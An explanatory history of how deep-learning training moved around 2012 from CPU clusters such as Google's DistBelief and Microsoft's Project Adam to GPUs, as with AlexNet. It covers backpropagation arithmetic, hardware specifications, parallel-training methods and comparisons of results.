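# The shift of deep learning from CPU clusters to GPUs around 2012

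## Background: how neural networks are trained, and on what machines

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Around 2012, the largest of these networks ran on CPU clusters, groups of ordinary servers linked to work on one job. A CPU (central processing unit) is a server's general-purpose processor, with a few fast cores that can run any program. Within a few years, most of this work had moved to GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first made for graphics that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

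Two projects show the contrast between training on CPU clusters and on GPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google, 2011) describes a network trained for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. The network had a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and was trained on 10 million unlabeled YouTube frames. The team used DistBelief, Google's in-house system for training on CPU clusters, and presented the work at a conference in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, 2012) describes a network of 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, trained in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming GPUs. A variant of AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs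 into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

This was never a race between the two machines, since the networks differed in size and did different jobs. Still, the gaming cards turned out to be the model for what followed. Why did they displace the cluster, when Google had already paid for the cluster and had far more of it? And what does the answer imply for the companies that have since filled data centers with GPUs and other accelerators, if a different learning algorithm were to displace the present one? (An accelerator is any chip added to a server to speed up one kind of computation. Besides GPUs, the term covers the TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks, first deployed in 2015.)

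### One training step

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps as the network runs over data. Each step has three parts. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. The backward pass computes each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The update then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

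*Backpropagation*, in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example small enough to do by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 0. Hidden unit A has weights 1 and −1, and hidden unit B has weights 0 and 1.

- **Forward.** Unit A computes 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1, and unit B computes 1×0 + 2×1 = 2. A simple rule then replaces negative values with zero, which leaves 0 and 2. The output unit has the weights 2 and −1, so the output is 0×2 + 2×(−1) = −2. The loss, half the squared error, is 2.
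- **Backward.** The slope of the loss at the output is the error itself, −2. Multiplying it by what each hidden unit sent forward gives the gradients of the output weights: 0 and −4. Multiplying it by the output weights carries the slope back to the hidden units: −4 for A and 2 for B. Unit A had been set to zero, so its slope becomes zero too. Multiplying B's slope by the two inputs gives the gradients of B's weights: 2 and 4.
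- **Update.** Suppose the step size is 0.1. B's weights go from 0 and 1 to −0.2 and 0.6, and its output weight goes from −1 to −0.6. Run forward again, the network now gives −0.6, and the loss has dropped from 2 to 0.18.

The forward pass took six multiplications, four in the first layer and two in the second. The backward pass took eight, not counting the zeroing rule, and the update needs six, one for each weight.

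A layer with inputs X and weights W computes the product XW. If G is the gradient passed back from the layer above, the gradient for the weights is XᵀG and the gradient to pass to the layer below is GWᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Each layer therefore needs three matrix products, one forward and two backward, except that the first layer can skip GWᵀ because there is no layer below it. In a deep network, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a full training step takes about three times as much as running the network.

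The update is a large share of the work in the toy example but a tiny share in practice, because a step normally processes a batch of examples together and updates the weights once. For a still modest network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, Dive into Deep Learning counts 203,264 multiply-and-add operations per example going forward and 205,824 going back. A batch of 256 examples therefore takes about 105 million operations, against some 200,000 parameters to update, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. The convolutional layers of an image network, which slide one small set of weights across a picture, use the same multiply-and-add operations.

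Inference, which is running a trained network to serve users, needs only the forward pass. It also needs less memory than training, because the backward pass reuses each layer's inputs. Training must therefore store those inputs, while inference can discard them as it goes. Even in the modest network above, training stores 268,800 of these values, compared with 203,530 parameters, and the number of stored values grows with the batch size and the number of layers.

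### A CPU and a GPU of about 2012

A CPU core devotes much of its circuitry to running unpredictable programs quickly. It predicts which way a program will branch, starts work that may turn out to be unnecessary, and keeps recently used data nearby in layers of cache. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, points out that neural networks need none of this, because most of them combine a handful of operations such as matrix multiplication. Every entry in a matrix product is computed the same way, independently of the others. A GPU suits this work because it has hundreds of simple cores, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers.

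The Xeon E5-2670, a server chip that Intel launched in early 2012, serves here as an example of a CPU of the time. The GPU is the GTX 580, which Krizhevsky and his coauthors used in Toronto. Its figures come from TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580*, which describes the standard version with 1.5 GB of memory, while the Toronto group had the 3 GB version.

| | Xeon E5-2670 (CPU) | GTX 580 (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
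| Launch | early 2012 | November 2010 |
| Cores | 8 | 512 |
| Clock speed | 2.6 GHz | 1.54 GHz |
| Peak arithmetic, operations per second | 0.33 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Memory | up to 384 GB | 1.5 GB or 3 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB per second | 192 GB per second |
| Power | 115 W | 244 W |
| Launch price, US dollars | about 1,552 | 499 |

The peak speeds are the number of cores times clock speed times operations per cycle. A GTX 580 core does two operations per cycle, a multiplication and an addition. A Xeon core does 16. Coutinho (2013) gives this figure for the next generation of the chip in a mailing-list post, *Intel Xeon E5-2600 v2*, and it also holds for this generation.

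Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, matters as much as arithmetic speed. If a GTX 580 processed one example at a time, it would read each four-byte weight for just one multiplication and one addition. At 192 GB per second, that would allow about 96 billion operations per second, 6% of the card's peak. Processing examples in batches raises this limit. AlexNet trained on batches of 128 images, so the card could use each weight for at least 128 multiplications per read. An algorithm's hardware fit is the share of a chip's peak speed it can use, and AlexNet's was good. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* puts the whole training run at roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Two GTX 580s at full speed would need a little over two days for that. They took five to six, which is around 40% of peak, though the operation count is rough.

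The card therefore has nearly five times the Xeon's arithmetic speed and nearly four times its bandwidth at a third of the price, though it needs a server to run in. The size of the gap depends on the CPU. Dive into Deep Learning compares the same card with a quad-core CPU of the period, which handles about 0.2 trillion operations and 20 GB per second, and finds a gap of eight to ten times. The gap is smaller against a whole server, which usually holds more than one CPU. The Dell machine in a test record from SPEC (2012), a body that publishes processor benchmarks, had two E5-2670s, with 16 cores in total, and 128 GB of memory. One gaming card has less than two and a half times the arithmetic speed of that server.

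GPUs, however, had less memory than CPU servers. Google's network had a billion parameters, which fill 4 GB at four bytes each, so it would not have fitted on a 3 GB card even before counting the values stored during the forward pass. It would have fitted easily in the Dell server. Even AlexNet was too big for one card, and Krizhevsky and colleagues name GPU memory as one of the two main limits on its size, along with how long they were willing to spend training it.

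A thousand of those Dell servers would have had about 200 times the peak arithmetic of the two Toronto cards. Google's machines were probably slower than the Dells, since its run came before the Xeon went on sale, but the cluster must still have had far more peak arithmetic than the cards, so this can't be why the cards won. A cluster's performance also depends heavily on how well its machines can work together on one neural network.

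### Spreading one network over many machines

There are two ways to divide the work, and Google used both. Model parallelism splits one network across several machines or chips. Le and colleagues spread each copy of theirs over 169 machines. Whenever a unit on one machine takes input from a unit on another, the value has to travel between the machines, and a gradient has to return on the backward pass. The team reduced this traffic by connecting each unit only to a small patch of the layer below, so that most connections stayed inside one machine. The Toronto group similarly put half the units on each of its two cards, which exchanged values only at certain layers.

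In data parallelism, copies of one network learn from different data and combine their updates. Google ran five copies, each on its own fifth of the frames. The copies shared one set of parameters, stored on machines called parameter servers, so that training produced one network that had learned from all the frames instead of five that had each learned from a fifth. In the simplest version, a copy fetches the current parameters before each batch, computes its gradients and sends them to the parameter servers, which use them to update the parameters.

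If a model has a billion parameters, each copy that exchanges them at every step sends about 4 GB and receives as much each time. Divided among 169 machines, that is about 24 MB each way per machine, which would take about a fifth of a second over a one-gigabit-per-second network link. A GTX 580 reads the same amount from its own memory in about an eighth of a millisecond. DistBelief allowed copies to exchange parameters only every few steps, which reduces traffic but means they work from older parameters.

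Adding machines can even slow training down. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, the main description of DistBelief, Dean, Corrado and colleagues split a speech-recognition network of 42 million parameters across varying numbers of machines. It ran fastest on eight, at only 2.2 times its speed on one. Beyond eight it got slower, because every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, and sending messages between machines took more time than the extra cores saved.

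### What a company can have sunk

By 2012 Google had spent heavily on its CPU clusters. Economists call money that has been spent and cannot be recovered a sunk cost. If a company buys a processor for 1,552 dollars and could resell it a year later for 400, its sunk cost is 1,152 dollars, because it can still recover the other 400 by selling. The textbook advice is to ignore sunk costs and compare only future costs and benefits, so past spending need not tie a company to its old machines. By the same logic, a company should replace a working machine when its running cost per unit of work exceeds the full cost per unit of a new one, including the purchase price.

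Machines are only one of the things a company may have sunk money into, and perhaps the easiest to give up. An ordinary server that no longer trains networks can do other work, so its owner may lose very little. A more specialized chip has fewer other uses. Either commitment is temporary, because hardware ages. Dean estimates that a machine-learning chip takes 18 to 24 months from the start of design to reach a data center, and must then typically stay useful for at least three years to be worth building.

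Software doesn't wear out on a schedule as hardware does, so a company can depend on it through several generations of machines. But a change of hardware could make DistBelief's code for passing messages among servers, or the Toronto group's hand-written GPU routines, at least partly useless, and neither had much resale value.

The skills engineers gained over years of hiding network delays on a cluster also matter less on a pair of GPUs, although experience splitting a neural network over 169 machines helps in splitting one over eight GPUs. The company paid for that learning but doesn't own it, and the engineers can retrain or leave.

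A company that moves to new hardware has to pay for code and training again. Hesitating over that expense is not the sunk-cost fallacy, because the money has not yet been spent, even if from outside the company looks unable to let go of its old machines. Only the money it already spent on the old code and training is sunk and, by the textbook advice, should be ignored.

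## The case for CPU clusters: Google's DistBelief

In their papers on DistBelief, Google's engineers argue that the networks they wanted to train were too big for a GPU, and that a large enough cluster could train faster than a GPU even when the network did fit.

Three other engineers at Google, the speech researchers Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, wrote in the 2011 paper *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* that GPUs were still "the exception rather than the norm in computing clusters" because of their cost, the reliability of their components and the difficulty of programming them. A company could invest in GPUs, or it could try to make CPUs fast enough that many of them together would do as well or better. The researchers left open which option was better and worked on making CPUs faster.

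Vanhoucke and colleagues measured how long a large network took to process one second of speech. A single CPU needed 1.36 seconds and an Nvidia Tesla GPU needed 0.49, or 0.02 when it processed 128 slices of sound at once. Rounding most of the network's numbers to 8-bit integers cut the CPU's time to 0.47 seconds, and also using batches of eight cut it to 0.36. A CPU could therefore keep up with a GPU in live speech recognition, where the slices arrive one at a time. In training, all the data are available from the start, so engineers can use large batches, and with those the GPU was still about 18 times faster than the improved CPU. CPUs could beat GPUs at training only by running bigger networks or using many more machines.

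### The memory objection

Dean and colleagues granted that GPUs had made it practical to train networks of modest size. Their objection was that the speed-up is small once a network does not fit in the GPU's memory, which was typically less than 6 GB. Their own largest network had 1.7 billion parameters, and at four bytes each the sum is short:

1.7 billion × 4 bytes = 6.8 GB

That is already too much, and training also needs another 6.8 GB for the gradients, plus room for the values stored during the forward pass. One DistBelief experiment used 81 servers, which reduces the parameters to 84 MB per machine.

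A GPU can still train a network too large for its memory if the parameters stay in the server's memory and are copied to the card in pieces. But a card like the GTX 580 could receive at most about 8 GB per second from its server, so copying 6.8 GB of parameters would take 0.85 seconds. Each batch would require copying them twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, which would take 1.7 seconds. If each parameter takes part in about six operations per image, a batch of 100 images needs roughly a trillion operations. The card could do these in 0.64 seconds at full speed, so it would spend most of its time waiting for parameters.

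Researchers usually avoided this by shrinking the network or the data. Dean and colleagues thought that approach worked well enough for speech but was less attractive for high-resolution images. Their speech network took in 440 numbers at a time, while a 200-by-200-pixel color frame in Google's YouTube experiment had 120,000.

Why not split the network over many GPUs, as Google split it over many servers? The obstacle was the network between the machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, estimated that copying 250 million parameters or gradients to other machines over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while their GPU code needed only milliseconds per image to compute the gradients. A slower chip loses less by waiting. (Coates and colleagues bought faster networking and trained a billion-parameter network on three GPU machines,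 but that was a year later.)

Google also had the servers. In its account of the YouTube experiment, it described spreading the network across "our CPU cores (in our data centers)". Dean and colleagues don't give this as a reason to prefer CPUs, but their design assumes a large cluster shared by many jobs, in which any machine may slow down, fail or restart without warning. Dean later wrote on X that the paper had demonstrated fault tolerance as well as scale. An advocate of CPUs in 2012 could fairly have added that to use a thousand servers for three days, Google only had to pay for electricity and give up the other work those servers would have done. GPUs would have been a new purchase and a new kind of machine for the staff to maintain.

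### How DistBelief trained a network

Dean had tried DistBelief's basic ideas, model parallelism and data parallelism, on a 32-processor machine for an undergraduate thesis in 1990, according to an interview with Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Neural networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power to work on real problems. By 2012 Google had far more computing power, but it was spread over thousands of individually unreliable machines.

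A researcher using DistBelief defined what each unit computed and what it passed up and down the network, and decided how to divide the network among machines. The software sent the messages between machines and spread the work over each machine's cores. If a unit on one machine fed fifty units on another, the software sent its value once instead of fifty times. The machines that shared a copy of the network still had to synchronize, because each layer is computed from the values of the layer below. When the speed-up was disappointing, the usual reason was that many machines were waiting for the slowest one.

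To train many copies of a model at once, the team developed Downpour SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard batch-by-batch way of training. Each parameter server stores and updates its own share of the parameters, which is a tenth if there are ten servers. Each copy fetches parameters and sends back gradients without waiting for the others. A failed machine therefore holds up only one copy, whereas in ordinary synchronous training it holds up the whole run, because all the copies must combine their gradients before any of them moves on.

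The drawback is that copies work from stale parameters. Suppose a network has a single weight w and a loss of w²/2, so the gradient is w. The weight is 10, the step size is 0.1, and copies A and B both fetch the weight. A sends back a gradient of 10, and the server moves the weight to 9. B then also sends a gradient of 10, although the gradient at the new weight is 9. The weight ends up at 8 instead of 8.1, which hardly matters. But if 200 copies all fetched the 10 before any of them sent a gradient, their combined updates would move the weight to −190.

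That is the worst case, since real copies report at different times, but it shows why adding copies becomes risky. Subtler inconsistencies arose because the parameter servers ran independently, so a copy could fetch some parameters that had received more updates than others. Dean and colleagues admitted that there was little theoretical assurance that any of this was safe for deep networks, but they found that it worked remarkably well in practice.

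Much of the credit went to Adagrad, an existing method that gives every parameter its own step size:

step size = γ / √(sum of the squares of all that parameter's gradients so far)

Here γ is a constant that the researcher sets. In the example above, a γ of 1 makes the first update move the weight by 1, as before. The second identical gradient moves it by 0.71 and the hundredth by 0.1. All 200 together move it by about 27, to −17, which is still an overshoot but much smaller than the one to −190. The method also suits a cluster, because a parameter server can calculate the step sizes using only the gradients it receives. Dean and colleagues conjectured that Adagrad stabilized the most volatile parameters by reducing their step sizes. As a further precaution, they trained a single copy of the model for about ten hours before adding the others.

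DistBelief's alternative to Downpour, Sandblaster L-BFGS, makes fewer updates, each in a better-chosen direction. L-BFGS is an older method that computes the gradient over a very large batch, then uses recent changes in the gradient to estimate how the loss curves and choose the direction of the next update. This requires arithmetic on several lists of numbers, each as long as the list of parameters. Sandblaster keeps those lists on the parameter servers, and a coordinating program sends the servers short commands. For example, to multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results for a billion parameters on ten servers, each server handles its own 100 million entries and returns one number. The coordinator then adds the ten numbers, so the 4 GB lists don't have to be sent over the network.

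The coordinator also gives out the training data in small portions, so that faster machines do more of the work. Near the end of a batch, it assigns the same portion to several copies of the model and uses whichever result arrives first. Google already used a similar method in MapReduce, its system for processing data across its servers.

### Was the cluster really faster than a GPU?

When Dean and colleagues spread a single copy of a model over more machines, the returns were modest. The speech network ran 2.2 times faster on eight machines than on one, a little over a quarter of the ideal speed-up. The 1.7-billion-parameter image network, whose units connected only to small patches of the layer below, ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines. That is about 15% of the ideal, which the blog post *Google DistBelief paper* (2017) calls "pretty poor". Still, a twelvefold speed-up cuts a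 year of training to a month, and a company with 81 spare machines might accept wasting most of their capacity.

The team used the speech network to compare the cluster with a GPU. The network classified the middle of a short snippet of sound as one of several thousand speech states, and it had 1.1 billion training examples. As baselines, the team trained one copy on eight machines with ordinary SGD and the same network on one GPU. They compared these with Downpour using 20 copies, with and without Adagrad; Downpour using 200 copies with Adagrad; and Sandblaster using 2,000 copies. The 200-copy Downpour run was the fastest, followed by Sandblaster, and the single copy on eight machines was the slowest. Dean and colleagues report that the cluster reached the same accuracy as the GPU in less than a tenth of the time.

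The stated goal was the best accuracy in the shortest time, "regardless of resource requirements". The paper gives the eight-machine split only for the single-copy run. If each of the 200 copies in the fastest run also used eight machines, that run took 1,600 machines, plus the parameter servers, compared with one GPU. This figure is an inference and may be too high. At eight machines per copy, Sandblaster's 2,000 copies would have needed 16,000 machines, but the paper's chart of machines used stops at 6,000, so at least some copies must have run on fewer than eight. With one machine per copy, the total for the fastest run would be 200.

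If the cluster was exactly ten times as fast as the GPU, it used 20 machine-hours for every GPU-hour with 200 machines, or 160 with 1,600. The GPU's advantage in peak arithmetic was far smaller. A GTX 580 had less than two and a half times the peak of a server with two Xeons. Google's machines were probably older than such a server, and the job may have used only some of their cores, but it seems likely that the cluster lost a great deal of computing time to waiting and to updates based on stale parameters.

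The experiment supports the claim that Google could train a speech network in less time on its cluster than on one GPU. That may be all that matters to a team that has idle servers and is waiting for results. But the experiment doesn't show that CPUs were a better purchase, because Dean and colleagues tested only one GPU, not a group of GPUs that cost as much as the cluster.

They themselves thought speeding up modest networks was the lesser benefit, and that the real advantage lay in training networks too large for one machine, let alone one GPU. Their example was the 1.7-billion-parameter network, which they trained with Downpour on 16 million ImageNet pictures in about 21,000 categories. It chose the right category for over 15% of test images, a relative improvement of more than 60% on the best earlier result they knew of. (This is accuracy, unlike AlexNet's similar-looking 15.3%, which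 is an error rate.)

### The "cat" experiment

The best-known use of DistBelief was the YouTube experiment, which trained a billion-parameter network on 1,000 machines. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which images contained them. They trained it as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An extra term in the loss kept most units inactive at any one time, which pushes each unit to respond to a particular recurring pattern in the data.

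The team then tested how well each unit, on its own, separated faces from other things in 37,000 new images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters, made from patches of the training images, scored 74%. When the team removed the frames in which a standard face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best unit scored only 72.5%, so the network had evidently learned about faces from the videos. Another unit, which gave the experiment its nickname, identified cat faces with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering no.

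Le and colleagues then trained the network further on labeled ImageNet pictures in 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with the previous best of 9.3%. This was good evidence for large networks but weaker evidence for learning from unlabeled video, because the same network trained from scratch on the labeled pictures alone reached 13.6%, achieving about two-thirds of the improvement.

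### Microsoft's Project Adam

Microsoft also built a CPU cluster to train deep networks, which Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues (2014) described in *Project Adam*. They wrote that researchers by then trained almost all deep networks on GPUs, which worked well as long as the network fitted on the two to four cards in a single server. They thought DistBelief scaled poorly and cost too much for what it did, and they aimed to show how much better a CPU cluster could be.

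Like DistBelief, Adam split networks across machines, trained many copies and used parameter servers, but its designers put much more effort into reducing data movement. They divided each network so that the part a machine was working on fitted in its processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. They also let a machine's cores update shared weights without taking turns, accepting that updates would occasionally conflict.

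They also changed what the machines sent one another. For a fully connected layer, an Adam machine sent the layer's inputs X and the gradients G from the layer above to the parameter server, which had processor time to spare and multiplied them to get the weight gradient XᵀG. For a layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs, the weight gradient contains 9 million numbers, while X and G for a batch of 100 images together contain 600,000, a fifteenth as many.

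The full cluster had 120 servers with 16 cores each. Chilimbi and colleagues used 62 of them for their main result: 48 to train the network, 10 as parameter servers and 4 to supply images. After ten days the network reached 29.8% accuracy on the 22,000 ImageNet categories, nearly twice Google's 15.8%. Within a day it had passed 13.6%, Google's result without unlabeled video. They reported that this earlier result had taken Google 2,000 machines for a week, or 14,000 machine-days. Adam's entire run took 620 machine-days. The 48 training servers had a combined peak of about 22 trillion operations per second, roughly equal to 14 GTX 580s.

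*On Welsh Corgis, Computer Vision, and the Power of Deep Learning*, a feature on Microsoft's website, described Adam as 50 times as fast as Google's system, but Chilimbi and colleagues claim only a comparable training time using one-thirtieth as many machines.

The design of Adam's network, and not just the cluster, probably explains a good part of the improvement. The network was convolutional, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, much like AlexNet, whereas Google's network had separate weights for every position in the image. A smaller Adam network, with 1.1 billion connections, reached 24% accuracy, while Google's network of about the same size had reached 13.6%. Chilimbi and colleagues also gave some of the credit to asynchronous updates, whose randomness may help a network cope with images it has not seen. On a small test of handwritten digits, asynchronous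 training scored 99.63% and synchronous training 99.39%. They could not repeat the comparison on ImageNet because synchronous training was far too slow.

Convolutional layers reuse their weights, so a network with 2 billion connections can have far fewer than 2 billion parameters. The most accurate network yet trained on this version of ImageNet may therefore have needed much less memory than the networks Google built DistBelief for, which would also weaken the memory objection.

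Chilimbi and colleagues nevertheless doubted that GPUs could simply replace CPUs in a cluster with parameter servers. A GPU computes so much faster than a network can deliver new parameters that it would either stall repeatedly or use parameters so old that training would probably fail.

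## The case for GPUs: AlexNet and the small GPU cluster

Most researchers trained networks on GPUs by the time Microsoft described Project Adam in 2014, but the practice was only a few years old. In 2012, supporters of GPUs could say that one graphics card trained an ordinary network many times faster than a CPU, and that anyone could buy one for about $500. They could not show that GPUs worked for very large networks until 2013, when a group at Stanford trained one the size of Google's on three servers.

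### Neural networks on graphics cards before 2012

The first people to run neural networks on graphics cards had to express the computation as drawing. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card for inference, but not training, with a small network that found text in images. They stored the network's weights and inputs as two textures, the images that games apply to the surfaces of objects, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. The card calculated each pixel's color by multiplying a row of one texture by a column of the other, so the finished image was a matrix product. An ATI Radeon 9700 Pro was about 20 times faster than a CPU, even though it spent 88% of its time creating the textures and only 12% on arithmetic.

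In *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006) trained a simple two-layer network on a GPU, where it ran a little over three times faster than on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. They tried a GPU because every PC already had one, whereas dedicated machine-learning hardware, they wrote, "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software".

The GPU's speed advantage was sometimes smaller than it looked. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) made their networks 3.1 to 4.1 times faster with a GPU. But they also made the CPU version 2.4 to 3.0 times faster by rewriting convolution as matrix multiplication and using a good library for it, so the GPU was only about a third faster than the improved CPU program.

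In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language similar to C for running ordinary calculations on its graphics cards. Until then, programmers had to translate every algorithm into graphics operations, which made the code hard to write and debug (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*).

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA at Stanford to train deep belief networks, which learn layer by layer from unlabeled data. Their GTX 280 card was 13 to 73 times faster than a dual-core CPU on fully connected networks. It was about 10 times faster on networks whose units connected only to small patches of the layer below, as in the networks Google later built. A four-layer network of nearly 100 million parameters, at least ten times the size of earlier ones of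 its kind, took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

The parameters stayed on the card throughout training because copying data between the card and the computer's main memory was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds in total, of which the multiplication itself took only 0.5% and copying took the rest.

Cireşan and his coauthors, who worked in Lugano, Switzerland, used the same model of card to train a plain network of 12 million weights to read handwritten digits. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, beating every published result, including those from much more elaborate methods. Training took 115 hours on the card and would have taken about six months on their CPU, which was 40 times slower. They concluded that "hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

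A year later the group moved on to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) report speed-ups of 10 to 60 times, with the largest networks gaining most. One pass through a set of object photographs took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU. They trained this network 100 times from different starting weights to see how much the results varied. At five passes per run, that comes to 12 days of GPU time and would have taken about two years on the CPU.

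The largest of these speed-ups are due in large part to slow CPU programs. The Lugano machine's Core i7-920 had a peak of about 85 billion operations per second, a nineteenth of the GTX 580's, so a 60-fold speed-up means that the CPU program used only a small part of its chip's capacity. In the Stanford experiments, the speed-up rose from 16-fold to 68-fold when the network grew from 4 million parameters to 37 million, mainly because the CPU's time per parameter more than tripled. The GPU's time per parameter fell by only 15%, although Raina and colleagues attribute the increase to the GPU's greater efficiency on large matrices. On the smaller networks the speed-up was 13-fold to 16-fold, and Google's speech researchers found an 18-fold speed-up for large batches over a CPU program they had carefully tuned. One GPU of those years was probably about 10 to 20 times as fast as one CPU.

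Convolutional networks trained on GPUs in Lugano won four image-recognition contests before AlexNet. Schmidhuber (2014), a member of the Lugano group, reports in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* that in one of these contests, on traffic signs, the networks made half as many errors as the human test subjects and a sixth as many as the best method without neural networks. Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that these contests used fairly small collections of images and did not change how most computer-vision researchers worked. Hsu attributes AlexNet's much greater influence to the size of ImageNet.

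### How AlexNet used its two cards

Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for small convolutional networks when Sutskever, a fellow graduate student, persuaded him in 2011 to try ImageNet. He trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent a year adjusting and retraining it.

AlexNet has about 650,000 units in eight layers, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. Its 60 million parameters fill only 240 MB, but training also needs memory for the gradients, a running record of past updates to every parameter, and the units' outputs for 128 images at a time. This did not fit on one 3 GB GPU, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two GPUs, with half of each layer's units on each.

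In layers 2, 4 and 5, units take input only from units on the same card. In layer 3 and the three fully connected layers, they take input from both. For each image, a card therefore needs these values from the other card on the forward pass:

- 21,632 going into layer 3
- 4,608 going into layer 6
- 2,048 going into layer 7
- 2,048 going into layer 8

That is 30,336 numbers, or 15.5 MB for a batch of 128 images at four bytes each. The backward pass returns as many gradients, for a total of 31 MB in each direction. The cards could read each other's memory directly, and at about 8 GB per second this exchange took 4 milliseconds. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, or about 840,000 batches, so each batch took a little over half a second, and the exchange used less than 1% of that time. If the two cards had been in separate machines on a one-gigabit network, the same exchange would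 have taken a quarter of a second and made each batch take nearly 50% longer.

The second card mainly made a larger network possible. A one-card network with half as many filters in most convolutional layers took slightly longer to train than the two-card network, and its top prediction was wrong 1.7 percentage points more often.

### How much of the result was due to hardware?

AlexNet's winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network trained only on the contest's images reached 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

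Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of the design choices separately. The table shows how much each reduced the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong.

| Design choice | Reduction in top-1 error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Averaging seven networks instead of using one | 4.0 |
| Keeping a middle layer instead of removing it | about 2 |
| A second GPU, and so a larger network | 1.7 |
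| Scaling each unit's output by its neighbors' | 1.4 |
| Varying the colors of the training images | over 1 |
| Letting the regions that pooling layers summarize overlap | 0.4 |

The second GPU is the only hardware on the list, and its effect is no larger than that of one middle layer. But the team never trained AlexNet on a CPU, so they didn't measure how much using GPUs at all helped. They also gave no figures for convolution, ReLU, dropout or labeled data, which were probably the four most important ingredients besides the GPUs.

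Convolution kept AlexNet small. The first layer has 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, or about 35,000 in all. If each of the layer's roughly 250,000 units had its own weights, as in Google's network, that layer alone would need 92 million, more than all of AlexNet has.

**ReLU** replaces negative values with zero. Most earlier networks used smooth functions that flatten out for large inputs, which slows learning. On a small test network, ReLU reached the same training error six times faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

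AlexNet applies **dropout** to two of its fully connected layers, switching off each unit in them with a probability of one half every time the network trains on an image. No unit can then depend on particular others, so the network is less likely to memorize its training images (overfitting). Dropout also roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

**Labeled data** came from ImageNet, whose creators had paid people online to sort the photographs. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a network with 60 million parameters would quickly memorize the older collections of around 10,000 images. Even 1.2 million images were too few, so the team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies. The CPU prepared the copies while the GPUs worked on the previous batch.

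GPUs and ReLU shortened training, while dropout and the large dataset lengthened it. One image takes about 1.4 billion operations on the forward pass and 4.3 billion in a full training step, so 90 passes through 1.2 million images take about 4.6 × 10¹⁷. This is less than the rough figure of 6.5 × 10¹⁷ from Dive into Deep Learning, and it implies that the two cards ran at about 30% of their peak instead of 40%. A server with two 2012 Xeons would have needed eight days at full speed, or nearly four weeks at 30% of its peak. A good CPU server could therefore have completed one training run, but in a year of trial and error, the cards had time for about 65 runs and the server, at 30% of its peak, for 13. The Xeon also went on sale only after Krizhevsky had begun, and few CPU programs of the time reached 30% of peak.

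By the same reckoning, ReLU sped up training about as much as the GPUs did. If the sixfold gain on the small network carried over to AlexNet, training on the two cards would have taken about a month without ReLU, instead of five and a half days. AlexNet also depended on labeled data, which faster hardware could not have replaced. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

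### Why AlexNet's score can't be compared with DistBelief's

AlexNet was right on 84.7% of its test images, with five guesses per image among 1,000 categories. Google's networks were right on 15% to 16% of theirs, with one guess per image among 21,000 or 22,000 categories. The tests were so different that random guessing would be right more than 100 times as often on AlexNet's.

The Toronto group's closest equivalent to Google's test used a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images. An AlexNet with one extra convolutional layer classified 32.6% of images correctly on its first guess, compared with 21.9% for the best earlier method. That is a relative improvement of about 50%, whereas Google reported more than 60% over its predecessors. AlexNet's accuracy was about twice that of Google's networks, but it chose among half as many categories.

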